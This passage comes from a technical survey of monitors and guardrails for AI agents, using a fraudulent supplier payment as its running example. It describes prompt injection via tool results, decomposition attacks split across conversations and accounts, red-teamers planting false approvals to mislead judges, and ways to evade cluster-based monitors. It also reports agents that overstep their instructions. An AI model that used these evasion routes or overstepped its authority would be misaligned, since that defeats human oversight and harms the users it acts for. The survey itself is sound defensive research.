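Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous no matter which company's chatbot produces them, so developers can list the forbidden topics in advance and train a classifier on examples. But whether a payment to a new account is harmful depends on the company's own records, which a general list of topics can't include.

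The cascade carries over to agents more easily, but its first stage also needs a joint view. The second stage receives only what the first escalates, so it can't catch an attack that the first stage misses. Suppose the first stage receives only the payment calls, and fraudulent calls look exactly like genuine ones. If it escalates 10% of the genuine calls, it will also escalate 10% of the fraudulent ones, and even a perfect second stage would miss the other 90%. In Anthropic's cascades, both stages judge the whole exchange.

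Probes are harder to copy because they need the model's activations, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually can't get, so the model's provider would have to run them. The low refusal rate may not carry over either, because Anthropic achieved it for a narrow set of weapons topics, and ordinary business actions such as payments are much harder to sort into harmful and harmless. If a company did match the rate of 0.05% per check, the 22 checks in a run with ten tool calls would stop at most 1.1% of harmless runs, which many companies could tolerate.

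## Judging a tool call against the task and the steps before it

The best moment to judge the finance agent's payment is just before the software sends it. By then the run contains the user's request, the supplier's email and the supplier's record, so a check could receive all three along with the call. Some existing guardrails compare the call only with the user's request, some also read every earlier step, and others judge the whole run after it has finished.

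*StepGuard*, which can judge either a proposed action or a finished run, uses u for the user's request, aₜ for the action the agent proposes at step t, and oₜ for that action's result. The history Hₜ consists of every earlier action with its result: (a₁, o₁), ..., (aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁).

| View | Inputs | In the payment example | What the check can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call and request | u, aₜ | The request to pay this month's invoices; the payment of 4,800 euros to the new account | Block the payment |
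| Call, request and history | u, Hₜ, aₜ | The same, plus the email and the supplier record | Block the payment |
| Finished run | u, and all actions and results | The same, plus the bank's response and the final answer | Alert someone, who may be able to recall the money |

The last two views both include the account number on file, but the finished run is available only after the money has gone.

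Other risks depend on early steps. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) builds runs with a risk planted near the start, for example in a tool description, that becomes dangerous only when the agent reaches a sensitive action much later. The benchmark labels a run safe if the agent encounters a risk and handles it properly, so assigning that label can require the finished run.

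### Rules that need memory

Security researchers studied monitors with memory long before language-model agents existed. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) traces the question of which rules a monitor can enforce to Schneider (*Enforceable Security Policies*, 2000). Schneider considered a monitor that observes a program's actions, knows nothing about what the program may do next, and can intervene only by stopping it. Such a monitor can enforce exactly the *safety properties*. These are rules that a run breaks at a definite step, and no later step can undo the violation.

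"No external message after reading a confidential file" is a safety property, and a monitor with two states can enforce it:

| State | Agent reads a confidential file | Agent sends an external message |
|---|---|---|
| Clean (the starting state) | Allow, and switch to "exposed" | Allow |
| Exposed | Allow | Stop the run |

A check without memory can't enforce this rule, because the rule allows a short message to an outside address after the agent has opened a public price list but forbids the same message to the same address after the agent has opened a confidential contract. The two-state monitor handles both cases correctly with one bit of memory, however long the run is.

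The monitor needs only a label that marks the file as confidential and a list of the company's own addresses. It doesn't have to read the contract, so nothing written in the file can influence it. But someone has to keep the labels accurate, and the rule also blocks harmless messages. Once the agent has opened one confidential file, it can't send a lunch order to a caterer. Rules that track where each piece of data came from can be more selective.

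A monitor for the finance agent would need a little more memory. It could store the account number that the supplier file returns for each supplier and stop any payment that doesn't match. This rule is also a safety property, because a run breaks it at the moment of the payment.

Some useful rules are not safety properties. *Security Policies as Membranes in Systems for Global Computing* gives the example of a rule that a program must follow every "lock" with an "unlock". A monitor that can only stop the program can't enforce this rule, because the unlock could still come later, and stopping the program early would leave the lock in place. A rule that a company's agent must report every payment to the accounts department would pose the same problem. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) describes *edit automata*, more powerful monitors that can suppress actions and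 insert new ones. Such a monitor could send the missing report itself.

Monitors with memory can keep much of the convenience of per-checkpoint evaluation. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) describes a system that splits a policy into parts, builds a small automaton for each part, and runs the automata side by side in the operating system's kernel. Each new event updates a memory that all the automata can read, and then each automaton takes a step. The run breaks the policy as soon as one automaton reaches a "violated" state. The rules remain separate, as with ordinary checkpoints, but the shared memory lets a rule depend on earlier events as well as the current one.

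*AgentTrust* uses a session tracker to protect coding agents. The tracker stores the agent's actions and looks for seven ordered sequences, including data theft, credential harvesting and data destruction. In one, the agent reads a file of secrets and later sends data to an outside server. In the paper's outline of the algorithm, a match raises the reported risk level but doesn't itself change the verdict, so a developer who wants to stop these sequences must also act on the risk level. The tracker also recognises only the sequences its author included.

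### Comparing a call with the user's goal

Fixed rules work when a developer can name the forbidden sequence in advance. For less predictable cases, several products use a language model to judge whether a call makes sense given the user's request.

OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, as it stood in November 2025, describes a ready-made check that runs before each tool call and again on each result. If a user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the agent proposes a weather lookup and a money transfer, the check flags the transfer. If the weather service returns the user's bank balance along with the temperature, the check flags the result. The check produces a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the developer sets the threshold for flagging.

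OpenAI tested the check on 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of which contained a misaligned action. The results for three of the six models it tried as judges were:

| Judge | AUROC | Misaligned actions caught at a 1% false positive rate | Median delay per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini (the default) | 0.993 | 98.6% | 1.5 seconds |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.943 | 0% | 1.2 seconds |
| GPT-5 | 0.9997 | 99.8% | 4.0 seconds |

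The nano model is another example of why AUROC alone is a poor basis for choosing a check. It has a high AUROC of 0.943 but would catch nothing for an operator who tolerates only 1% false alarms.

The test cases also seem to have been easy. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a half-hour meeting with a colleague, and the agent also requests the user's bank accounts. A judge needs little more than the names of the two tools to find that suspicious. An AUROC of 0.993 on such cases doesn't predict how well the check would work when the harmful call uses the same tool that the task requires.

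Lakera's Dangerous Deviation detector has a narrower condition, flagging a tool call only if the action is dangerous and nothing in the user's or developer's instructions warrants it. Dangerous actions are those that leak data, gain extra access or privileges, or destroy systems. The detector does not flag harmless calls that are only off topic. In Lakera's example, a shopper asks a support agent about an order, and the agent tries to send customer records to an outside address. The detector flags the call and returns advice for the agent, which includes asking the user to confirm the destination.

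Lakera treats the system prompt as trusted, so the detector can accept an action that either the system prompt or the user's message authorises. This should prevent false alarms about routine actions that users never mention, but an overly permissive system prompt can also authorise a dangerous call.

AlignmentCheck, the goal comparison in Meta's LlamaFirewall, is a similar check.

The fraudulent supplier payment passes a check that compares it with the user's goal. The user asked the agent to pay this month's invoices, and a payment to a supplier fits that request. OpenAI says its check does not flag "related actions that help accomplish the goal." The payment also falls outside Lakera's three kinds of danger. Even if Lakera's detector treated it as dangerous, both the user's request and the system prompt would appear to justify it.

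Goal comparison works best when an attack changes what the agent is doing, such as when a planted instruction makes it export customer records while answering a question about shipping. In the payment example, the attacker keeps the task the same and changes only the account number. Comparing the tool call with the user's request can't reveal the change because the user never mentioned an account number.

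### How well judges use the history

A judge that receives the history could compare the two account numbers. *TS-Guard*, the guardrail in *ToolSafe* (2026), receives the user's request, the earlier steps and the proposed call. It answers three questions in order: whether the request is harmful, whether the call is linked to an attack by a third party, and whether the call is safe. *ToolSafe* includes the first two questions because it found these features to be especially good indicators of unsafe behaviour. The request for the supplier payment is harmless, so the verdict would depend on whether the model recognises an email that contains no command as an attack.

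*StepGuard* builds on this approach with training data that requires a guard to consider the earlier steps. Its generator writes a run that contains one unsafe action, then keeps everything before that action and writes two safe continuations. In one, the agent refuses to go on. In the other, it notices the risk and finishes the task another way. The generator also writes a harmless run that uses the same tools, so a guard trained on these groups can't do well just by learning that certain tools, such as payment tools, are dangerous.

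StepGuard's developers then used it to guard an agent on two prompt-injection benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Compared with no guard, it reduced the mean attack success rate by 77.3% and the share of ordinary tasks completed by 2.8 percentage points. The first figure is a relative reduction, so if 20% of attacks had succeeded without the guard, for example, about 4.5% would succeed with it. This is a good result for a model with only 4 billion parameters, but the developers measured it themselves, and all their main tests used the same underlying agent.

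Comparing StepGuard with Llama Guard 3, a filter for harmful text, shows which attacks require the earlier steps to detect. On steps from AgentHarm, whose tasks are openly malicious, the text filter did better, with an F1 of 82.3% against StepGuard's 75.2%. On steps from AgentDojo, where the user is innocent and the attack arrives in a tool result, StepGuard scored 93.0% and the filter 26.1%, so a developer could reasonably use both.

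#### An outside test of 20 guards

In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 existing guards, of which 13 were general language models acting as judges and 7 were specialised guardrails. They took runs in which an agent had completed a task perfectly, changed one step in each to introduce one of 12 types of risk, and cut the run off at that point. The guard had to decide whether the run was safe before the agent's next action took effect. The set has more than 1,000 runs, and the risks include prompt injection, leaked data, invented arguments and misleading tool descriptions.

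Most of the guards were close to useless when they had to answer only "safe" or "unsafe". They were scored on *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of unsafe runs flagged and the share of harmless runs passed, so a coin toss scores 50%. The best score was 62.8%, from OpenAI's openly available model gpt-oss-120b when it was given a description of the risks. It flagged 69% of unsafe runs but also 43% of harmless ones. General models tended to flag nearly everything, while several specialised guardrails passed nearly everything.

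The breakdown by type of risk is more worrying for the finance agent. The same model caught at least 93% of injections in tool results and of the various data leaks. But it flagged only 18% of runs in which the agent had invented a value for an argument, less than its false alarm rate on harmless runs. As with the fraudulent account number, the tool is right and only the value is wrong.

Some judges did much better with a more specific question. When Chen and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B to choose between "harmless" and four categories of risk, its balanced accuracy rose from 48% to 84%, and its false alarm rate fell from 90% to 16%. It put 93% of the runs with invented values in the right category. Other models did not improve, and gpt-oss-120b did worse, but the scoring was also stricter because a model now had to name the correct category. A developer would therefore have to test the wording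 on the model that will act as judge.

Models' scores on the benchmark correlated strongly with how well they handle structured data (0.79) and hardly at all with how well they resist jailbreaks (0.05). Agent runs contain many nested fields and tool descriptions, and a judge that misreads them can't reason about the risk. A model's reputation for refusing harmful requests is therefore a poor guide to how well it would judge tool calls.

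The judges' accuracy was stable for runs of up to about 22,000 characters and rose for longer ones, possibly because the agent's behaviour made up more of the text and the tool descriptions less. This may not hold for much longer runs, and *AgentTrust* puts a typical Claude Code session at more than 100,000 tokens.

#### Stopping at the right time

Some risks become clear only gradually. Sun and colleagues built PASTABench from 1,139 runs in which danger accumulates over several steps. In one, a warning identifies certain files as critical, and the agent later deletes them in bulk without confirmation. For each run, they marked the turn with the first sign of danger and the turn at which continuing would cause irreversible harm. At every turn, a monitor received the history so far and had to decide whether to let the agent continue.

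For a perfect result, the monitor had to stop the run between those two points and name the right type of risk out of 13. GPT-4o did best, with 40.7%, and the average over 16 models was 28.2%. These scores would be higher if they measured timing alone. On average, the monitors stopped 46.6% of runs too early, before the first sign of danger, and only 0.4% too late.

These early stops are effectively false alarms, because nothing in the run had shown a danger yet. A monitor that decides at every turn can make this mistake at each one. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better, but even Gemini 3 Pro, one of the newest in the test, stopped too early in 32% of runs.

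Judging a finished run doesn't guarantee accuracy either. StepGuard correctly judged 89.2% of the completed runs in R-Judge but 71.2% of those in ATBench, a newer benchmark. GPT-5.4 scored 91.8% on R-Judge and 65.9% on ATBench. The R-Judge scores are hard to interpret because a run's length is almost enough to tell whether the benchmark labels it safe or unsafe.

### Whether a judge should read tool results

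Tool results can include text written by an attacker, which can influence a judge that is itself a language model. Withholding the results keeps that text from the judge, but also withholds evidence such as the account number on file.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this choice in unusual detail. Claude Code normally asks the user to approve commands and file changes. Users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic worried that they had stopped paying attention. In auto mode, a language-model classifier replaces most of these approvals. It checks commands, web requests and calls to outside services, but skips some actions, including file reads and edits within the project.

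The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, including earlier ones. Anthropic removes everything else the agent wrote, so that the agent's claims, such as that the user already agreed, can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes all tool results, which is its main defence against prompt injection. The earlier calls still give the classifier useful context, such as when the agent runs a script it wrote earlier and the classifier can judge what the script does.

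Anthropic argues that the classifier rarely needs tool results. If a file contains an instruction to send secret keys to an outside address and the agent obeys, the classifier can block the call, whatever prompted it, because the user never asked for it.

However, the classifier can't determine where a value came from. In Anthropic's example, an agent acts on a computing job called "abc123" that the user never mentioned, and the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. An account number in a payment call would pose the same problem.

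Auto mode has a second check that does read tool results. It looks for attempts to take over the agent and adds a warning to the agent's context when it finds one. Anthropic points out that an attack has to get past both checks, which is hard for an email that contains instructions. But the supplier's email contains only a plausible account number. If a finance agent used the same design, neither check would have enough information to detect the harm, because one would receive the email without the payment and the other would receive the payment without the email or the supplier record.

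A stricter classifier wouldn't solve this. Auto mode treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it. In one of Anthropic's cases, a user asked the agent to cancel "my job", the agent guessed which job that was, and the classifier blocked the deletion. This rule, applied strictly to payments, would block genuine account numbers from invoices along with the fraudulent one.

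#### What the shielded classifier misses

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions | 17% missed |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% missed |

With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. The classifier misinterpreted the request in these cases, so giving it the tool results might not have helped.

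Anthropic's classifier did worse on the set of overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. These results support giving a coding agent's classifier only the user's messages and the tool calls, but the test set didn't include frauds that only a tool result could expose.

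Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compares the classifier with people. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding tasks and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell to about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests, while the classifier's stayed level. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

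Anthropic also commissioned a test of 72 indirect prompt injections, with ten attempts at each. None succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against its latest models without auto mode, so the test could show little about how much the checks help. The results are more informative for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol. Automatic review of the agent's actions cut the attack success rate from 19.0% to 5.8%. OpenAI has since released a new version of that review.

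#### Facts from a trusted source

A developer can give a judge more context without giving it the attacker's text. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier facts about the environment. Before the agent publishes code, for instance, the software now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Before the agent runs a command that could discard work, the classifier receives the current state of the project's files.

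The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. It improved even on the subset of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, catching about half of those it had previously missed while missing about 2% of those it had previously caught. However, Anthropic changed the classifier's rules at the same time, so the extra facts may not account for all of the improvement.

The same approach suits the finance agent. Before each payment, ordinary software could pass the judge only the account number on file, which gives an attacker almost no way to persuade the judge. This works only if the supplier file is correct. If an employee has already updated it from the fraudulent email, the account numbers will match.

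### Long histories and repeated false alarms

Reading the whole history at every step takes a lot of compute on long runs. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the judge processes about 5 million tokens for a 100,000-token run.

Developers can reduce the computation this takes in several ways. *AgentTrust* divides the context into blocks, computes a short fingerprint of each one, and compares the fingerprints with those from the previous check to find which blocks have changed. It then reuses the old verdict, has the judge evaluate only the new material, or repeats the full evaluation. Judging only the new material could miss harm that depends on an old block. *TRACE* compresses long runs before judging them, but the evidence it looks for includes hidden triggers and sparse clues, which are easy to lose in compression. A classifier like auto mode's has less to read because it never receives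 the tool results.

*Agent Safety From Within* (2026) uses the model's internal states to look for harmful runs. This approach has the same main advantage and limitation as Anthropic's probe for chats.

OpenAI's goal check with its default model would also add about 30 seconds of delay to a run with ten tool calls, if none of the 20 checks on calls and results overlap. The two-state monitor does only a table lookup at each step. This speed is a good reason to use fixed rules wherever a developer can state them.

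Even a low false alarm rate matters in a long session. At auto mode's rate of 0.4%, a session that sends 100 calls to the classifier has about a 33% chance of at least one wrongly blocked call, if errors are independent. The classifier keeps the rate this low with two stages, like Anthropic's cascade for chats. The first stage wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless calls, and the second clears most of them. The second stage also clears some dangerous actions, so the miss rate on the 52 real cases rose from 6.6% after the first stage to 17% after both.

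A wrongly blocked call does less damage if the agent can carry on. Anthropic's auto mode returns the reason for the block to the agent, which can then look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software hands the decision to the user, or ends the run if no user is present.

False alarms are harder to tolerate when they share a cause. A strange but harmless email stays in the history, where it can make a judge more likely to flag every later call, and a monitor in the "exposed" state blocks every external message until the run ends. An agent that needs to send three such messages would reach auto mode's limit of three blocks in a row, even though nothing new had gone wrong after the first.

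## Harm spread over several agents, sessions or accounts

A monitor that reads a whole run still sees only part of any harm spread over several runs. Suppose the company adds a second agent to keep the supplier file up to date. On Monday, this agent reads the thief's email and changes the supplier's account number. On Friday, the finance agent looks up the supplier, finds the new number and pays 4,800 euros to it. A monitor of Friday's run compares the payment with the record, and they match. Monday's run contains only a routine change of bank details.

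As with single items, monitors that judge each run separately can't stop this fraud without also stopping legitimate work, because either run could occur when there is no fraud. A monitor that linked the runs could hold the first payment to a recently changed account until someone had called the supplier.

To link runs, a monitor has to work out which ones belong together. How hard this is depends on where the pieces are:

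| Where the pieces are | What connects them |
|---|---|
| Several messages in one conversation | The conversation itself |
| Several conversations from one account | The account's identifier |
| Several agents in one organisation | The software that carries their messages, or a relay that they all use |
| Several accounts | Similar content, or signals such as a shared payment card |

### Division within one conversation

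In a *decomposition attack*, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless. If all the requests arrive in one conversation, a monitor only has to read more of it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measures how much this helps. It compares 17 monitor configurations, at false positive rates of up to 10%, on about 6,200 agent transcripts that include decomposition attacks, prompt injections and harmless counterparts.

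A monitor using Google's Gemma 4 as the judge caught 78.4% of decomposition attacks when it read only the agent's current message, and 94.3% when it also read everything before that message.

A third version read the same text but judged whether the tasks in the conversation were harmful, rather than what the agent was doing. It caught 95.6% of decomposition attacks, but on prompt injections its AUROC was 0.52, close to chance, compared with 0.985 for the monitor that judged the agent's actions. The harmless runs in that test also contain planted instructions, which the agent refuses, so hostile text alone doesn't distinguish them from attacks.

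The benchmark also scores timing. Its *harm window* begins when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends with the tool call that achieves the attacker's goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first alarm falls inside this window. On decomposition attacks, the best Gemma monitor's first alarm fell inside the window in 49.5% of cases, compared with 43.3% for the monitor that judged actions. Most of the other alarms were too early, as in PASTABench.

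An early alarm can still prevent the harm, so these scores understate how many attacks the monitors would stop. But early alarms also interrupt agents that would have behaved well. Pramod and colleagues built transcripts in which the agent refuses at the point where it would first have done harm. Monitors that judged actions flagged 28–48% of these transcripts on most of the models tested.

One language model wrote the agents' messages and simulated the tools, and language models also marked where the harm began in the decomposition attacks, so the benchmark is better for comparing monitors than for predicting how they would perform in a real product. It scores each transcript alone, so it can't compare monitors that link conversations.

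### Several conversations from one account

Starting a new conversation clears the agent's context, but the attacker keeps everything the earlier conversations produced. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) gave nine models the parts of two harmful projects, a phishing kit and an incendiary device. The average attack success rate was 18.7% when they sent all the parts in a single prompt, 26% when they sent them as successive messages in one conversation, and 37.4% when they sent each part in a new conversation.

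An attack counted as successful if it produced at least half of the components on the researchers' list, so not every success was a finished weapon or phishing kit. Refusals made up a smaller share of the failures when the parts arrived in separate conversations, which suggests that the models were less likely to recognise the goal. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, did not become meaningfully more vulnerable when the parts were split this way.

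The paper's detector keeps an inventory for each account. Experts first list the capabilities that each kind of attack requires. A language model then reads the AI's outputs in each conversation, ignoring the user's stated reasons, and marks each capability as present (1) or absent (0). The account's inventory is

V = v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ ... ∨ vₙ

where vⱼ is the list of marks for conversation j and ∨ means "or", applied to each capability separately. Suppose an attack needs four capabilities and three conversations produce the marks 1000, 0100 and 1000. The inventory is 1100, or two of the four. Repeated and harmless conversations add nothing, and the detector flags the account once the inventory contains a chosen share of the required capabilities.

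In a test with 336 scenarios, a detector that judged each conversation separately caught 44.6% of attacks, while the inventory caught 75.0%. In both cases, about 95% of the alarms were correct. A simpler method, which collected an account's 20 most suspicious messages and gave them to a judge, caught 72.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from joining the conversations, and the inventory itself added little.

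The inventory was more useful when an attacker filled the history with copies of one conversation. With 25 copies, the inventory caught 66% of attacks and the simpler method caught 43%, although the simpler method did better with 15 copies.

The inventory can be used to detect only attacks that experts have broken down in advance, and the study covered just two. Isak and Dressman also assume that the attacker keeps using the same account.

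### Agents that work together

When several agents share a task, the messages between them can contain pieces of a harmful action. *MAS-Guard* combines local checks inside each agent with checks on the whole system. The local checks look for injections in user messages and tool results, and for consequential tool calls that the user's request doesn't support.

For the system-wide checks, a developer writes an *Agent Charter* for each agent, describing its role, its permitted abilities, and the messages it may send and receive. Fixed rules enforce the allowed routes and message formats. A language model performs the *semantic* checks, which compare the content of each message with the charters of its sender and receiver.

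In the paper's example, one agent queries a database, another sends notifications, and a third coordinates them. A fixed rule could stop the database agent from contacting the email service directly, and a semantic check could stop it from passing on private records. In one test run, a task about a quiz for one student grew into a request for every student's records. The local checks and the fixed rules allowed the request, but the semantic check blocked it.

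The researchers switched the checks on separately to find out what each part contributes. The table gives the attack success rates for agents based on GPT-5.6 Terra. Agent Security Bench tests single agents, while ACIArena tests groups in which an attack can spread from one agent to the next.

| Checks in use | Agent Security Bench | ACIArena | All six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 24.0% | 27.1% |
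| Local checks only | 15.0% | 23.8% | 7.8% |
| System-wide semantic checks only | 36.6% | 12.0% | 21.7% |
| Full system | 13.2% | 11.0% | 4.8% |

These results are a good reason to keep local checks after adding system-wide ones. On Agent Security Bench, local checks provided nearly all the protection, and the difference between 15.0% and 13.2% is within the margin of error. On ACIArena, local checks made almost no difference, while the semantic checks halved the attack success rate. The average over all six benchmarks favours local checks partly because more than half of the attacks come from two single-agent benchmarks.

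The full system lowered the agents' score on harmless tasks only slightly, from 50.0% to 48.4%. But an AI system wrote the charters from each benchmark's documentation and sample tasks that were not used in the test. A company without representative samples might write less effective charters.

When several checks disagree, *MAS-Guard* applies the most restrictive verdict. It is therefore still a form of per-checkpoint evaluation, with more context at each checkpoint. A developer can also set a deadline for the system-wide checks, which can create a coverage gap because a message goes through if the checks don't finish in time.

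#### One attacker, several unconnected agents

An outsider could also send similar injections to unrelated agents in one organisation, such as a programming agent, a customer-support agent and a data-analysis agent that belong to different teams. Each team's guardrail might then record one odd event, and nobody would connect the three.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, link such sessions at a relay that carries all the agents' traffic. For each session, they compute numerical fingerprints of the order and outcome of its tool calls, its timing, and the writing style of its prompt. The score for sessions s and s′ is

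K(s, s′) = 0.6 × tool similarity + 0 × timing similarity + 0.4 × style similarity

The researchers chose the weights using a calibration set with known attackers. Timing got a weight of zero on that set but might be useful in other traffic.

The score distinguished pairs of sessions by the same attacker from unrelated pairs with an AUROC of 0.82. Detectors designed for single sessions did little better than chance at this task. The researchers built the test data around invented attackers, so the signal may be weaker in real traffic.

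Another problem is that a thousand sessions form 499,500 pairs, so even a 1% false positive rate would produce nearly 5,000 false links. Park and colleagues propose their method as a second stage after local guardrails, which would still classify each session as safe or unsafe.

### Attacks divided among accounts

A service that sells access to its agents can't assume an attacker will use one account. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) cites a case Anthropic reported in 2025. Attackers used Claude Code against 30 targets and divided the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive work. Anthropic identified the operation later by combining evidence from separate sessions.

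In the paper's threat model, the attacker can open any number of accounts. The attacker uses each account to ask an agent for one harmless-looking part of a cyberattack, then combines the answers with software outside the service. The monitor can read every account's requests and the agents' actions, but it has to find the attack within a much larger volume of harmless traffic and stop it before it succeeds.

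Dividing a task this way could make it too hard to complete, so the researchers first tested whether such attacks work. Working alone, the openly available model gpt-oss-120b solved none of ten hard security exercises. When it coordinated GPT-5.2 agents that each received only a narrow subtask, it solved 37–40% of the exercises.

A standard monitor based on GPT-4.1 mini then checked one agent's context at a time for the attacks. At modest false positive rates, it caught almost every attack divided within a single context, but only 20% of those distributed over several, where each context contained much weaker evidence.

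#### How the monitor links accounts

The researchers' own monitor is *stateful*, which means that it keeps information from earlier requests, including those from other accounts. It processes each new request as follows:

1. The standard monitor gives the request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. Another model converts the agent's context into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
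3. The software compares the embedding with the centres of existing clusters. It adds the request to the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. The cluster stores its most suspicious contexts and discards duplicates.
5. If the request is fairly suspicious, or the cluster has accumulated enough suspicion from other sessions, a language model reads the related contexts together and decides whether to refuse the request.

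The total suspicion in a cluster determines only when the judge reads the contexts together and can consider how they relate. If every piece of an attack looked completely ordinary, the scores would stay low and the judge might never receive the pieces. The monitor therefore depends on attacks leaving at least weak traces in each account.

Clustering also keeps the monitor fast by letting it compare each new request only with the cluster centres, which are far fewer than the earlier transcripts. Comparing the request with all N transcripts would take time proportional to N, and regrouping all of them would take time proportional to N². For about 99% of requests, the delay was close to that of the standard monitor, while the rest had to wait for the judge.

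#### How much linking helped

The researchers mixed attacks into simulated traffic from coding agents and web chats. They called all the conversations in one attack a *campaign*, and counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
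| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The standard monitor did much better here than in the first test, where it caught 20%, probably because a campaign gives it many chances to refuse something. A fair estimate of the benefit of linking accounts therefore compares only results within this table. At the same false positive rate of 1.47%, linking accounts raised the share of campaigns caught by about 11 percentage points. When both monitors caught 85% of campaigns, the stateful monitor refused fewer than half as many harmless conversations as the standard one.

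It also stopped campaigns earlier. At the setting that caught 85%, it took 25.4 harmful steps to detect them, while the standard monitor took 37.2 at a setting that caught 68.3%.

The false positive rates are still high for a commercial service. One simulation had 272 attack conversations hidden among 27,200 harmless ones, so a rate of 4.30% would mean refusals in about 1,170 of the harmless conversations. Anthropic's classifiers for weapons topics refused 0.05% of real traffic. The test's rate is higher partly because its policy was deliberately strict and treated security exercises as forbidden, and partly because ordinary programming can closely resemble parts of a cyberattack.

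The advantage also narrowed as the share of harmless traffic grew. A large service could have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each one that is part of an attack, and the researchers didn't test ratios that high.

#### Two months of red-teaming

Over two months, six red-teamers made more than 100,000 attacks on successive versions of the monitor, using 1,159 user IDs. They could read the monitor's suspicion scores and cluster assignments.

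They found two main weaknesses. An attacker could delay the review by scattering the pieces of one attack over neighbouring clusters, and ambiguous examples caused false alarms by staying in a cluster's memory too long. Brown and colleagues changed the monitor to consider several related clusters at once, remove duplicates, and rank the stored contexts by suspicion.

The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks. Attackers refining a jailbreak tend to try variants from different accounts, so the judge could read several attempts together. As related activity accumulated in other sessions, the monitor flagged more requests. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose early and then levelled off.

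Some red-teamers planted false approvals and classifier results to mislead the judge, so a judge that reads text from many accounts also gives attackers more ways to reach it. The monitor caught this tactic in 528 of 644 sessions (82%). The monitor also caught all 29 attacks that were split up within one conversation. The researchers don't report an overall rate for attacks spread over several accounts, which would have been the most useful result. They conclude that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

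### When nothing connects the accounts

If nothing observable connects an attacker's accounts and their requests look like those of other customers, no monitor can detect that one person is collecting the answers. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves this even for an ideal monitor that has exact information about what each answer makes possible. The bound on partial views therefore also applies to a monitor of the whole service.

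Sun and colleagues also tested an adaptation of the clustering monitor on traffic that included harmless requests for the same capabilities the attacker wanted. The monitor was allowed to refuse at most 1% of those requests and 0.5% of unrelated harmless ones, and within these limits it blocked no attacks. This is consistent with the earlier comparison, where the lowest false positive rate was 1.47%, but it suggests that the monitor would help little at a service that tolerates very few false alarms.

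### The privacy cost of linking

A service can link accounts more reliably if it knows more about its users, most of whom are innocent. Isak and Dressman suggest using payment methods, device fingerprints and IP addresses, which are harder to spread over several accounts than user IDs. Sun and colleagues point out that strong identity checks reduce access as well as privacy. For example, a service that requires a bank card excludes people who don't have one.

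The designs differ in how much they must store. An inventory of capabilities could consist of a few yes-or-no marks for each account, with no conversation text. But the marks never expire, so a web developer who has built login pages and email tools for years could collect some of the same marks as a phisher. The clustering monitor stores text from suspicious conversations and shows it to a judge alongside text from strangers. Once software has computed fingerprints of writing style, it no longer needs readable text, but the fingerprints could also link accounts that someone keeps separate for good reasons, such as a work account and one used for medical questions.

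Mistaken links can also harm people. Colleagues often share an internet address, and families may share a payment card. If a monitor merges their histories, harmless requests from several people can look like parts of one attack. The system may then refuse one user because of what another asked, and the company can't fully explain the decision without revealing the other person's conversations.

Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions", and their warning about false alarms applies even to monitors that read one conversation at a time. Brown and colleagues measured the delay that linking causes but not its effect on privacy, so a company can't use their results to compare the two.

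Linking is easiest to justify in an organisation that already keeps records of its own agents' work. The company in the payment example could connect Monday's change of account with Friday's payment using two business records, without reading any customer's conversations. For a public service, an 11-point increase in campaigns caught may justify the intrusion if the campaigns are serious cyberattacks, but probably not if they are minor breaches of its terms of service.

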